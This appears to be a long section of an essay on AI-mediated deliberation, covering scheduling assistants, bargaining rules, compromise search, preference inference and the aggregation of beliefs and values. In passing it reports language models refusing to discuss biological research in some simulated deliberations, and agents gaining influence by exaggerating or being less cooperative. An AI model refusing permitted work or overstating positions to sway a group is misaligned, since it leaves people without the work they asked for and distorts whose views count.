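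In the second study, Lawless and colleagues tested the translation of preferences into code. They took preferences from the diaries, set them in an invented organisation with 32 employees, and compared code from GPT-3 and GPT-4 with functions that software developers had written. They got the best results when a model first reworded each preference as a short rule. GPT-4's code then ran 97% of the time. When it ran, 96% of the time slots it accepted were suitable, and it found 94% of the suitable slots. Both models were worse at judging whether they had enough information to write the function, and were wrong for about one preference in five.

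In the third study, ten people used MeetMate for tasks that the researchers had mostly designed to be difficult. The language model made 14 errors. In one, a participant asked for a meeting after 11 am and the model reversed the inequality, so the function accepted only times before 11. Like swapping Ana's scores, this makes the search look for the opposite of what the person asked for. The model also reversed another participant's 24-hour limit, and that participant formed an incorrect theory of what the system was doing. Participants saw the suggested times and short explanations, but not the code or the list of preferences, so they had little chance of finding such errors.

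Current models write much better code than GPT-3, which this study's system used, so they would probably reverse fewer inequalities. But better coding wouldn't fix two of the errors, which arose because the participant and the model used different definitions of a term. In one example, the definitions put the start of the afternoon at different times.

The study also showed that a search can help people discover what they want. One participant insisted that they preferred the first available time, until they considered a meeting at the end of a day that had started at seven. A system should therefore expect some preferences to emerge only in response to a proposal.

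### Mediators that maximise the product

MeetMate serves the organiser and uses little about the other attendees beyond their free and busy times. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration of bargaining between a buyer and a seller. Language models look for offers on the buyer's behalf, but ordinary code sets the price. The floor is the least the seller will accept, and the ceiling is the lower of the catalogue price and the most the buyer will pay. The code maximises (ceiling − price) × (price − floor), which puts the price halfway between the two. If the buyer will pay up to $1,000, the catalogue price is $1,050 and the floor is $910, the price is $955 and each side gains $45. Two numbers are enough to describe both sides' preferences because price is the only issue, but most deliberations are not that simple.

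Mediator.ai, a service that launched in April 2026, applies Nash's rule to agreements in general. Its founder, posting as sanity in *Show HN* on the forum Hacker News, writes that even experts have trouble producing the utility functions the rule requires. According to sanity, language models are also poor at estimating utilities directly but good at comparing two drafts. Sanity says a system can estimate utilities from many such comparisons. A language model interviews each side about its preferences. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best drafts so far, then searches for an agreement that all sides are likely to accept. This account comes from the product's founder, who gives no test results.

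Nash's rule requires the system to compare drafts with the fallback of no deal, as well as with each other. Comparisons between drafts may let a model correctly infer that Ana prefers one to another, but not whether she prefers either to no deal.

People may also disagree about what the fallback is. In the service's fictional example, Maya and Daniel have agreed to share a business equally, but Maya now wants 70%, and the proposed settlement starts at 60/40. Some forum commenters thought this was unfair to Daniel, while another pointed out that the settlement gives him a way back to an equal share. If the fallback is the existing agreement, 60/40 gives Daniel less money than no deal, so Nash's rule could select it only if something else in the settlement made up for that. But 60/40 may be a large gain for him if the fallback is closing the business.

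More generally, the rule gives more to whoever would do better without a deal. If two people divide 100 points and neither gets anything without a deal, the rule gives them 50 each. If one of them could get 40 points without a deal, the rule gives that person 70 and the other 30, so each gains 30 from the deal. Because the rule takes unequal power as given, a town that wants a fair agreement between a landlord and tenants who have nowhere else to go may not want to use it.

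### Looking for a compromise between texts

A system can also search without any scores. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) represents each person's ideal text as an embedding and looks for new texts whose embeddings lie between them. Everyone starts as a coalition of one. In each round, the mediator picks two coalitions that are close together and averages their embeddings, weighted by the number of members. If a coalition of three is at 0 on a line and a coalition of one is at 8, the average is 2.

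An average of two embeddings isn't a sentence, so the mediator has GPT-3.5 write ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' texts, then proposes the one whose embedding is closest to the average. In the basic version, members accept the proposal if it is closer to their ideal text than the status quo is. Those who accept form a new coalition, and the process ends when one coalition contains a majority.

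Briman and colleagues define the compromise as the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the two texts, and equate this with the weighted average. But the weighted average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances. Minimising the weighted sum of unsquared distances would put the compromise at 0 in the example, which is the larger coalition's own text. Their simulations with texts use the average.

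In these simulations about global warming, the method needed 4.8 to 5.5 rounds on average, depending on the prompt. It took 7.5 rounds when GPT-3.5 wrote only one sentence per round, and 41.8 when the sentence was random. Generating several candidates and choosing between them therefore seems to help, as it did in the Habermas Machine.

The results don't show that people would like the compromises, and Briman and colleagues leave studies with people to future work. They assume that people prefer texts closer to their own, but acknowledge that this may not hold everywhere. Their simulation can't test the assumption because the simulated participants vote according to the same kind of distance that the mediator tries to reduce. Tests of standard embeddings on real participants' votes give the assumption little support.

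Distance also can't represent a trade. Ana's ideal is early hours with low fees, and Ben's is late hours with high fees. The text halfway between them might propose midday hours and medium fees. If a half-measure is worth half the points, each of them gets 50, much less than the 80 and 70 they could have had from a good trade. On a square with hours along one side and fees along the other, the two possible trades are early hours with high fees and late hours with low fees. Both corners are equally far from Ana's and Ben's ideals, so a mediator that uses only distance can't tell the good trade from the bad one. To do that, the mediator needs information about which issue matters more to each person.

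### Keeping track of uncertainty

Scores inferred from a conversation are guesses, so a system can attach probabilities to them. In the simulation by Konishi and colleagues, an agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about what another party wants. When a party speaks, GPT-4.1 reduces the remark to a target, such as an issue, and a stance, such as "prefer". The method assumes that a party who puts weight *w*ₓ on issue *x* will express a preference for it with probability *w*ₓ / Σ*w*. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that fit the remark.

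For example, let a system start with two equally likely hypotheses about Ana: 80 points for early hours and 20 for low fees, or the reverse. She says that early hours are important to her. The probability of this remark is 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, so the probability of the first rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second similar remark would raise the probability to 0.94. The agents also learn from each other's offers. They compare how much an offer would be worth to the party making it, under each hypothesis, with how much that party is probably aiming for at that stage.

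Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations with each method. In the versions below that estimate preferences, all six agents did so.

| Method | All six parties agree | At least five agree, including both veto holders |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no explicit estimates | 37% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 guesses the scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| Probabilities updated from offers | 56% | **92%** |
| Probabilities updated from offers and remarks | **62%** | 89% |

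Most of the improvement came from tracking probabilities. Adding the remarks raised the rate of full agreement by six percentage points but slightly lowered the rate of agreement among five. Even with prompting alone, an agent proposed a workable deal at some point in 97% of the negotiations, so the agents' main difficulty was settling on such a deal rather than finding one.

The reason the direct guesses did so badly is less clear. The lead agent's estimates were almost equally accurate in both cases, with a mean squared error of 163 for the guesses and 159 for the full method. The researchers suggest that the full method did better because its errors were spread more evenly across the parties, but they did not test this. All the parties were simulated, and the method assumes that they speak honestly.

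### Choosing the next question

Konishi and colleagues use probabilities to make better offers. A mediator could also use them to decide what to ask. The expected value of information is the average value of the best deal after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best deal without it:

value of asking = E[max over *d* of *V*(*d*) given the answer] − max over *d* of E[*V*(*d*)]

Here E is the average over all possibilities, weighted by the probability the system assigns to each, and *V* is the quantity the search maximises. For the pool, *V* is the product of Ana's and Ben's gains. After Ana's first remark, there is still a 0.2 chance that her scores are the other way round.

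| | Ana's scores are 80 and 20 (probability 0.8) | They are 20 and 80 (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hours, high fees | 5,600 | 1,400 | 4,760 |
| Late hours, low fees | 600 | 2,400 | 960 |
| Ask first, then pick the better deal | 5,600 | 2,400 | **4,960** |

Without asking Ana which issue matters more to her, the system should pick early hours with high fees, which gives an average product of 4,760. If it asks first and she answers clearly, the average rises to 4,960, so the question is worth 200. The whole gain comes from the one case in five in which her answer changes the deal and raises the product from 1,400 to 2,400.

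Suppose the system is also unsure whether Ben's scores for high fees and late hours are 80 and 20 or 60 and 40, and considers both equally likely. Early hours with high fees is the better deal in either case, so asking Ben is worth nothing. If the system chose questions by entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the section on extraction, it would still ask him, because its uncertainty is 1 bit about Ben and only 0.72 bits about Ana. If it chose by the value of information, it would ask Ana, because her answer could change the agreement.

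The calculation ranks the possible questions, but the organisers still have to decide when one is worth asking, because the 200 is in units of the product and not in minutes of Ana's time.

This method requires explicit uncertainty. If the record held only the numbers 20 and 80 for Ana, the system would treat them as certain, value every question at zero, and never detect that the numbers were reversed. Overconfidence has nearly the same effect, since a 0.01 chance that Ana's scores are reversed makes the question worth only 10. Free text often contains signs of doubt, such as Dana's "I think", but a program can't use them in this calculation until somebody converts them into probabilities.

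The value of a question also depends on how reliably the system interprets the answer. Suppose it misreads Ana's reply one time in ten. If it reads her as saying that low fees matter more, the probability that her scores are reversed rises from 0.2 to 0.69, still below the 0.83 above which late hours with low fees would be the better choice. The reply can't change the deal, so the question, worth 200 with a perfect reading, is worth nothing.

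Asking twice would still help if the two misreadings are independent. Two replies in favour of low fees would raise the probability to 0.95 and change the deal, so the pair of questions is worth 122. But a system that calculates the value of one question at a time would never ask the first.

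## Separating what people believe from what they want

When Ana and Ben bargain over the pool, they know what each deal would give them. The outcomes of most public decisions are less certain. Residents voting on whether to lower the voting age have to predict what a younger electorate would do, so their votes depend on both what they expect to happen and what they want.

Suppose lowering the voting age to 16 would lead the council either to spend more or to spend less. Omar wants more spending and puts the chance of it at 0.8. Ruth wants less spending and puts the chance of more spending at 0.2. Each assigns a value of +1 to the result they want, −2 to the other result, and 0 to keeping the voting age at 18.

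Expected utility is the standard formula for combining beliefs and values. For an option *a*, it is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*)

where *s* stands for each way things might turn out, *P*(*s*) for the probability the person gives it, and *U*(*a*, *s*) for how much they would value the result of *a* in that case. Lowering the age is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 to Omar and 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 to Ruth. Both scores are above 0, so both vote to lower it, and an attitude matrix shows +1 for each of them.

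Suppose a study convinces them both that the chance of more spending is 0.5. Lowering the age is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 to each, and both turn against it. If the study instead convinces them that the chance is 0.9, Omar's score rises to 0.7 and Ruth's falls to −1.7. A mediator that has only their votes would treat them as allies and couldn't predict either change.

This is an identification problem. Data identify a person's preferences if only one set of preferences fits the data, but many sets fit a vote. Even knowing the exact score of 0.4 wouldn't be enough to identify them, since someone who puts the chance at 0.5 and values the two results at +1.8 and −1 would have the same score.

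### Working back from choices

In theory, a mediator could separate a person's beliefs from their wants by observing more of their choices. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the statistician Leonard Savage's model, in which a consistent person's choices among all possible options reveal their probabilities exactly, and their utilities apart from the choice of scale. For example, a mediator could ask Ruth to choose between two bets with the same small prize. She wins the first if the council spends more, and the second if someone draws a red ball from a box of 100 balls. If she has no preference between the bets when 20 of the balls are red, she assigns a probability of 0.2 to the council spending more. This works only if she chooses consistently and the prize is worth the same to her whatever the council does.

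*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer about a person without assuming that the person chooses well. It describes a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, not the reward function or the planner.

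They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that ignores what the person wants and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Ruth's vote is therefore consistent with her not caring about the result. She might also be perfectly rational and want only to vote exactly as she does, or she might want the opposite and reliably choose whatever serves her worst.

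Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity, scientists' usual reason for dismissing such explanations, doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd ones contain little else. A realistic explanation must also account for the strength of each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner in an explanation produces another that fits just as well and is about as short.

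The claim about absurd explanations holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that realistic explanations are longer, but leave this as a conjecture. Observing the person more wouldn't change the result, because they already assume that the observer knows how the person would act in every situation.

People still infer what others want all the time, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what a sensible person is like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that an AI system also needs them to infer what people want. Konishi and colleagues' negotiating agents use one such assumption, that a party mentions an issue in proportion to how much it cares about it. If a system fills in "belief" and "preference" fields from votes alone, the entries depend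 heavily on such assumptions, so designers should state them where participants can dispute them.

### What stated reasons add

Suppose Ruth had written, "Young people have seen what debt does. They'd make the council cut back, and about time." A reader would learn her prediction from the first part and her wish from the last three words. Dana likewise makes a prediction about the class in her paragraph and hints at a wish for informed voters.

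Writing is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it. A system that takes Ruth at her word assumes that she is sincere and knows what she believes and wants. But this assumption is much easier to accept than a guess about her biases, and the system can ask her whether it has understood her.

It won't always be true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. People may also exaggerate a prediction if they know a program will use it (see "What structuring costs participants and organisers").

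### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin calls agreement like Omar and Ruth's "spurious unanimity". He first presented the argument in 1997 as a criticism of the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

In Mongin's example, an international organisation will pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its richer, fast-changing neighbour if the poor country's people agree. Some of them hope the bridge will bring in foreign goods and ideas and end the old way of life. The rest value the old way of life and think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this as a case for building it.

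He argues that an outside observer needs a reason to favour the bridge, and that a bare preference isn't one. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons, which conflict here. The observer doesn't have to oppose the bridge, but the unanimity doesn't settle the question.

Mongin largely accepts that a unanimous vote is binding whatever the voters' reasons. He separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that the people's decisions are legitimate because the people made them, and he doubts that spurious agreement is enough to call democratic sovereignty into question. His argument therefore doesn't justify a mediator in overruling Omar and Ruth, but it does give the mediator a reason to tell them, before they vote, that they expect opposite results.

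In Savage's model, if two people's probabilities differ at all and they disagree about which of two outcomes is better, there are infinitely many pairs of options that they would rank the same way for opposite reasons. Most of these options would never come up in a real town, so this result doesn't show how often such spurious agreement occurs in practice.

If people's beliefs and values are stored in separate fields, a program can check whether a person's preferences would hold under other people's beliefs. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* describes a test for this that the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed. Each person keeps their own values and scores the options again using each other person's probabilities in turn. A preference is robust if it stays the same with each set of probabilities.

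| Chance of more spending | Worth to Omar | Worth to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Omar's belief) | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 (a shared forecast) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 (Ruth's belief) | −1.4 | +0.4 |

If the two people swapped beliefs, neither would still support the choice. Metschl points out that people may insist on their choice anyway, since they see no reason to adopt a belief they are sure is false.

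Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. In a variant of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both accept the bridge. By this standard, Ana and Ben's deal for the pool would also be spurious, because each puts up with one half of it to get the other.

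This part of the argument is less convincing. Ana and Ben will both get what they expect, whereas lowering the voting age will certainly disappoint either Omar or Ruth. Recording beliefs separately makes it possible to distinguish a fair trade from a bet that one side must lose. The Deliberative Reason Index (see "Checking whether an outcome fits the participants' views") addresses the same issue differently, by comparing agreement on reasons with agreement on options.

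### Averaging beliefs and values separately

If a mediator averages each separate field across the group and then calculates the best option, it can reject a policy that every member supports. Omar and Ruth both support lowering the age. Their average probability is 0.5, and their average value is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 for more spending and also −0.5 for less. The program therefore calculates a value of −0.5 for lowering the age and rejects it.

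In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also require the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option if everyone prefers another. They prove that only a dictatorial procedure for combining beliefs, in which one person's probabilities become the group's, meets all these conditions. A town that wants to combine the two fields separately must therefore accept one person's probabilities or give up at least one of the other two requirements.

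Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* for giving up part of the Pareto principle. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If both think so, at least one is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, but they don't argue that society should stop it.

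Gilboa and colleagues require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone gives the same probabilities to the outcomes of the options. (Formally, if everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too.) This weaker condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities and values are each a weighted sum of its members'. So averaging beliefs and values separately is defensible, as long as the town accepts that the result may sometimes contradict a unanimous vote. Gilboa and colleagues find this encouraging, partly because a government might use a proof that people's views can't be combined as an excuse to ignore minorities.

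Averages have other problems, however. Mongin gives an example in which two people hold the same belief and an observer who knows this should conclude the opposite. Suppose 10 of 100 balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who draws a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, which would make the total odd. Someone who draws a black ball expects a total of zero, which is even. If both say "odd", both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

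Each person gives "even" a probability of 0.1, so the average is also 0.1, but the true answer is certainly "even". If the two could hear each other's answers, they would work this out. This is a good reason to let people discuss their predictions before a program combines them, and to record what each prediction is based on. Dana's doubts about what sixteen-year-olds know come from coaching. If a teacher has similar doubts from marking exams, together they have more evidence than either has alone, and averaging their predictions would not reflect that.

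Averaging can also give inconsistent results when people learn something new. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, changes the numbers in the duel example and supposes that one of the duellists may have a better weapon. Everyone then learns that he doesn't. If the group averages the men's probabilities and then updates the average, it values the duel at about +0.08 and favours it. If each man updates his own probabilities before the group averages them, the group values the duel at −0.19 and opposes it.

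Dietrich proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a group can avoid this only by taking an ordinary average of values and a geometric average of probabilities. For two people with equal weight, that means multiplying their probabilities for each possibility, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. However, if anyone with some weight gives a possibility a probability of 0, the group's probability for it is also 0. A simpler safeguard for a town may be to keep every resident's record and have residents update their own beliefs before combining them again, though the group's plans could still shift in ways that its earlier averages wouldn't predict.

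### When the reasons win and the conclusion loses

Systems often record reasons as yes or no instead of as probabilities, which leads to a related problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

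| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is therefore liable if the court counts votes on the premises, but not if it counts votes on the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

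Their other example is closer to public deliberation. Three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three workers accept each premise, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A system that decided by majority vote on each premise would impose it anyway.

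The first two premises are beliefs, and the third is closer to a value, so a mediator with separate fields for beliefs and values could easily produce this result. The reverse happened to Omar and Ruth, when averaging their fields led to the rejection of a policy they both wanted.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that if a procedure accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, treats all people alike and treats all propositions alike, it can't always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements that includes all its implications. Treating propositions alike means that the same pattern of votes must lead to the same verdict on every proposition.

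Groups can avoid contradictions by relaxing a condition. If they accept a proposition only when it gets more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, where *k* is the number of propositions, they never contradict themselves, but they may decide very little. With three propositions, the judges would need more than two thirds, so none of the majorities in the table would be large enough.

Discussion could also help. Suppose an odd number of people, each with consistent views, can line up so that, on every proposition, those who say yes stand at one end and those who say no at the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, so the majority's views are consistent too. List and Pettit mention that deliberation might bring views closer to this pattern, but note that not everyone agrees.

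It may be more practical to let some propositions decide the others, as the court does when it counts only the premises. But people have to agree on which propositions decide, and List and Pettit note that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. Dana might reason that the class works, so the age should come down. A neighbour who is sure the age should not come down might infer that the class must not work. A town that records reasons as well as votes should decide which of them count before it sees the results. Otherwise, whoever runs the system can choose the count that suits them.

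### Inferring both from language

Someone has to fill in the fields for all these calculations. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to translate sentences into a probabilistic program. Such a program describes a situation with random variables and can compute which values are likely given the information it receives.

In one illustration, people choose where to have lunch. The program has a variable for how much each person values each restaurant, and another for whether each restaurant is open. It also has a planner that picks the route that best balances the value of the food against the effort of getting there. The language model translates "likes" into the condition that the value is above 0, and chooses suitable thresholds for words such as "loves" and "hates". The program then infers what else would explain people's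 actions. If Alex loves pizza but walks away from the pizza place, the program infers that the place is probably closed.

A simplified version shows how words help to separate the unknowns. Suppose Alex likes pizza with probability 1/2, the pizza place is open with independent probability 1/2, and he goes there exactly when both are true. If he goes elsewhere, three equally likely cases remain, so the probability that he likes pizza and the probability that the place is open each fall to 1/3. If someone adds that he likes pizza, the only remaining case is that the place is closed.

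Wong and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, with deliberately small examples. The program can draw these conclusions because the planner models people as choosing sensible routes, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The program also infers whether the pizza place is open, not whether Alex wrongly thinks it is. Wong and colleagues leave modeling people who are uncertain about the world to future work. This is a serious gap for a mediator, since Omar and Ruth agree only because at least one of them has the odds wrong.

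A mediator could instead ask a language model directly which of Dana's sentences are predictions and which are wishes. Summaries organised around beliefs need the same sorting (see "Keeping text and structure together"). Singh's thesis gives some reason for caution, because small models often reported value conflicts that weren't there, though larger models may well do better. Even labels that look right to a reader might not show what a person's vote depends on. A stricter test would be to have the model predict whose votes would change if a forecast changed, then give participants the new forecast and count the correct predictions.

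### Whether people keep the two apart

Perhaps beliefs and values cannot be separated. Dana values informed young voters at +10, presumably because she thinks they would choose better councillors, who would run the town better, so her "value" contains more predictions. Mongin reports this criticism of theories that trust unanimous values but not unanimous preferences under uncertainty. The critics argue that every outcome is a bundle of further uncertain outcomes, and he finds this point powerful. Values can also influence beliefs. Dana's 0.8 confidence in the class may come partly from liking the idea of it.

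One reply is that a mediator only needs to separate beliefs from values as far as the disagreement requires. If everyone in town wants informed voters and they disagree only about whether a class would produce them, the +10 can stay as it is. If a resident doubts that informed voters choose better councillors, the mediator can move that prediction into its own field. The separation could always go further, but the town can find out whether a trial in two schools would change Dana's mind without a complete account of what she ultimately wants.

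The mediator can also find out whether someone's position depends on a belief without asking for a number. It can ask Dana, "If the trial showed that the class made no difference, would you still want to lower the age?" If she says yes, her support didn't really depend on the class, even if her paragraph suggests it did. It can ask Omar and Ruth, "If you knew that the council would spend more, would you still lower the age?" Omar would say yes and Ruth would say no, so the question distinguishes them even though their votes are identical. These answers are people's predictions of their own reactions, which can also be wrong.

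## Checking whether an outcome fits the participants' views

Suppose the town lowers the voting age to 16 once the schools teach civics, and the organisers want to know whether this fits what residents wanted. If they check only after the decision, they will probably find that it does, because they can explain almost any result as a fit. Dana got her condition, Omar got a lower voting age, and Piotr got the civics class he had voted for. If the town had instead kept the age at 18 but introduced the class, the organisers could have said that Piotr got everything he wanted, Dana got the class, and Omar would have better-prepared sixteen-year-olds on his side next time.

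A target set in advance can show that an account of the outcome is too favorable. For example, if residents ranked the options before the process began, anyone can check the rankings and see that lowering the age with a class was only the second choice of both Omar and Piotr.

The organisers could use one of three targets. They could ask residents afterwards how satisfied they are, much as the Habermas Machine's participants rated its statements. This needs no earlier record and can cover wishes that no form had room for, but residents may be rating a pleasant discussion more than its result. (People can also rate how well a summary represents them, as "What is lost when text becomes data" describes.)

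Or they could have a language model read what each resident wrote and judge whether the result fits. A model can take a condition like Dana's into account, but it may be too generous, as the grader in Singh's thesis was with faulty extractions.

Finally, they could calculate the distance between the result and the preference each resident recorded beforehand. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but any mistake in the record carries over into the score. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) used all three targets in one project, and they behaved very differently.

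### Policies that nearly everyone accepts

The project tests AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individual people. In the first experiment, a language model simulated these people by playing 368 personas, each with its own backstory. An agent interviewed each persona, and then five agents discussed rules for "AI swarms", large groups of AI agents that coordinate with little human direction. After each round of messages, a separate Policy Writer agent drafted three to ten rules. The Policy Writer could end the discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth.

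All 1,000 deliberations stopped at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The personas then rated how well the policy represented their perspective, giving it an average of 4.65 out of 5. Each persona had named the one rule it most wanted before the discussion, and 90% of the time it found that rule in the final policy.

Anthis and colleagues also showed each persona a policy from a group in which it had no agent. The personas gave those policies an average of 3.97 and found their favourite rule in 69% of them, so most of the high score in these results had nothing to do with being represented. The policies also resembled one another, and 916 of the 1,000 required human approval for some kinds of action. A rule like that is easy to accept when it doesn't specify which actions need approval or who bears the burden of the delay.

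The favourite rule was set in advance as a target, but a language model playing the persona decided whether a rule in the policy was "the same". Some of the leniency may have come from the model, and real people might be harder to satisfy.

### Distance from a recorded budget

The researchers had groups divide a budget among four priorities so that disagreements would last. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent for using personal data, limiting government surveillance, minimising AI systems' use of data, and giving people ownership of their data. More money for one priority means less for another, so clever wording cannot satisfy everyone.

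Each persona stated its preferred budget before the discussion. If *b*ᵢ is the percentage it wanted for priority *i* and *g*ᵢ is the percentage in the group's final budget, then

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |*b*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ|

Suppose a persona wants (40, 30, 20, 10) and the group settles on (25, 25, 25, 25). The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. This sum counts each point moved from one priority to another twice, so the formula halves it to 20 and subtracts that from 100, giving a similarity of 80. A score of 80 means that a fifth of the money would have to move to match the persona's budget. Identical budgets score 100, and budgets that fund none of the same priorities score 0.

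A group could choose an equal split without considering anyone's views and still score 80 with this persona, so evaluators need a baseline. Anthis and colleagues provide one in a replication that used only Google's Gemini models. The final budgets had an average similarity of 74.99 to the budgets of personas whose agents took part and 68.77 to those of personas whose agents didn't, a difference of about six points.

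The measure also ignores which priority a person cares about most. With the same persona, a final budget of (60, 30, 10, 0) would score 80, the same as the equal split. Someone who cares mainly about the first priority would be happier with this budget than with the equal split, while someone who wants every priority to get something would be much less happy.

An average score across a group can hide a poor result for a minority. Suppose three residents want to spend a town's whole budget on road repairs and a fourth wants to spend it all on the library, and each resident's score is the percentage of the budget spent as they want. If the town spends everything on roads, the scores are 100, 100, 100 and 0, an average of 75. If it gives the library a quarter of the money, the scores are 75, 75, 75 and 25, and the average falls to 62.5. An evaluator who judges only by the average would favour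 spending everything on roads, even though the fourth resident gets nothing they want.

### Who gets more influence

Anthis and colleagues used budgets as the target, which let them test what gives an agent influence over the result. They ran 6,000 deliberations and excluded 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947. They randomly varied six things: how long the agents' messages were, how cooperative the agents were, how analytical they were, whether they argued for specific percentages, when they spoke, and which of five companies' models they ran on.

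Agents had more influence if their personas included instructions to write at length, be less cooperative or state preferences in numbers. Agents who spoke later in a round also had more influence. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Telling agents to be more analytical made no significant difference. The Gemini replication, with another 6,000 deliberations, gives the size of most of these effects.

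| Change | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-point scale | +0.34 |
| Arguing for the persona's exact percentages | +2.45 |
| Arguing for exaggerated percentages | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later in the round | +0.44 |

At that rate, an agent that writes 100 words per message instead of 5 gains about 3.4 points, more than half of what a persona gains from having an agent in the discussion at all. The personas' ratings of written policies would probably not have revealed this, because the personas rated even other groups' policies highly.

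Personas avoided percentages in their interviews, so an agent without the extra instruction had to work out a budget from ordinary sentences, whereas an agent with it had the exact figures that the researchers later used to score the result. Some of the 2.45 points may therefore reflect what the other agents failed to infer from the text, and some may come from numbers being more persuasive or easier for the Policy Writer to use. In either case, a resident who explains her view in a paragraph could lose influence to one who gives percentages.

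In the main experiment, exaggerating helped significantly less than stating the true percentages, and in the replication the two did about equally well. But the exaggerating agents followed one fixed script, and people who learn how a system works may find better ways to exaggerate (see "What structuring costs participants and organisers").

### What 746 people thought of the process

For the last experiment, the researchers recruited real people online to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. They preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data, which protects a study much as a recorded preference protects an evaluation.

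Each of the 746 participants went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic and with no other human taking part. In Direct Discussion, they joined a group chat with four AI agents playing other personas. In Pluralistic Agents, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the chat. In Single AI, one model interviewed them, read four mock interviews with personas, and wrote the budget alone.

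When participants compared the three at the end, they gave Direct Discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, Pluralistic Agents 6.9 and Single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues summarise the results as the share of the gap between Single AI and Direct Discussion that the agents recovered. This share measures how far being represented takes people from only giving an interview towards taking part themselves. The effects below are in standard deviations.

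| Measure | Agents above Single AI | Direct Discussion above Single AI | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The researchers report the first two shares, and the other two can be calculated from the effects they report. Their headline figure of 68% is therefore the highest of three possible figures for satisfaction. The gaps are also fairly small, and the agents and Direct Discussion did not differ significantly on fairness.

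Only one of the six items in the satisfaction questionnaire is about the budget. Others are about whether the process is "pleasant to use" or whether the participant would recommend it to a friend. Participants were more satisfied with all three processes if they already used AI, had positive attitudes towards it or tended to give socially desirable answers.

Participants also entered their preferred budgets before each process, so the researchers could have calculated how close the final budgets came to those preferences. The study doesn't report this comparison for the human participants. It shows that people found it acceptable to have an agent speak for them, but not that the final budgets fitted what they wanted.

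Participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately, although one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for Direct Discussion. This fits Lazar and Manuali's view that taking part is valuable in itself.

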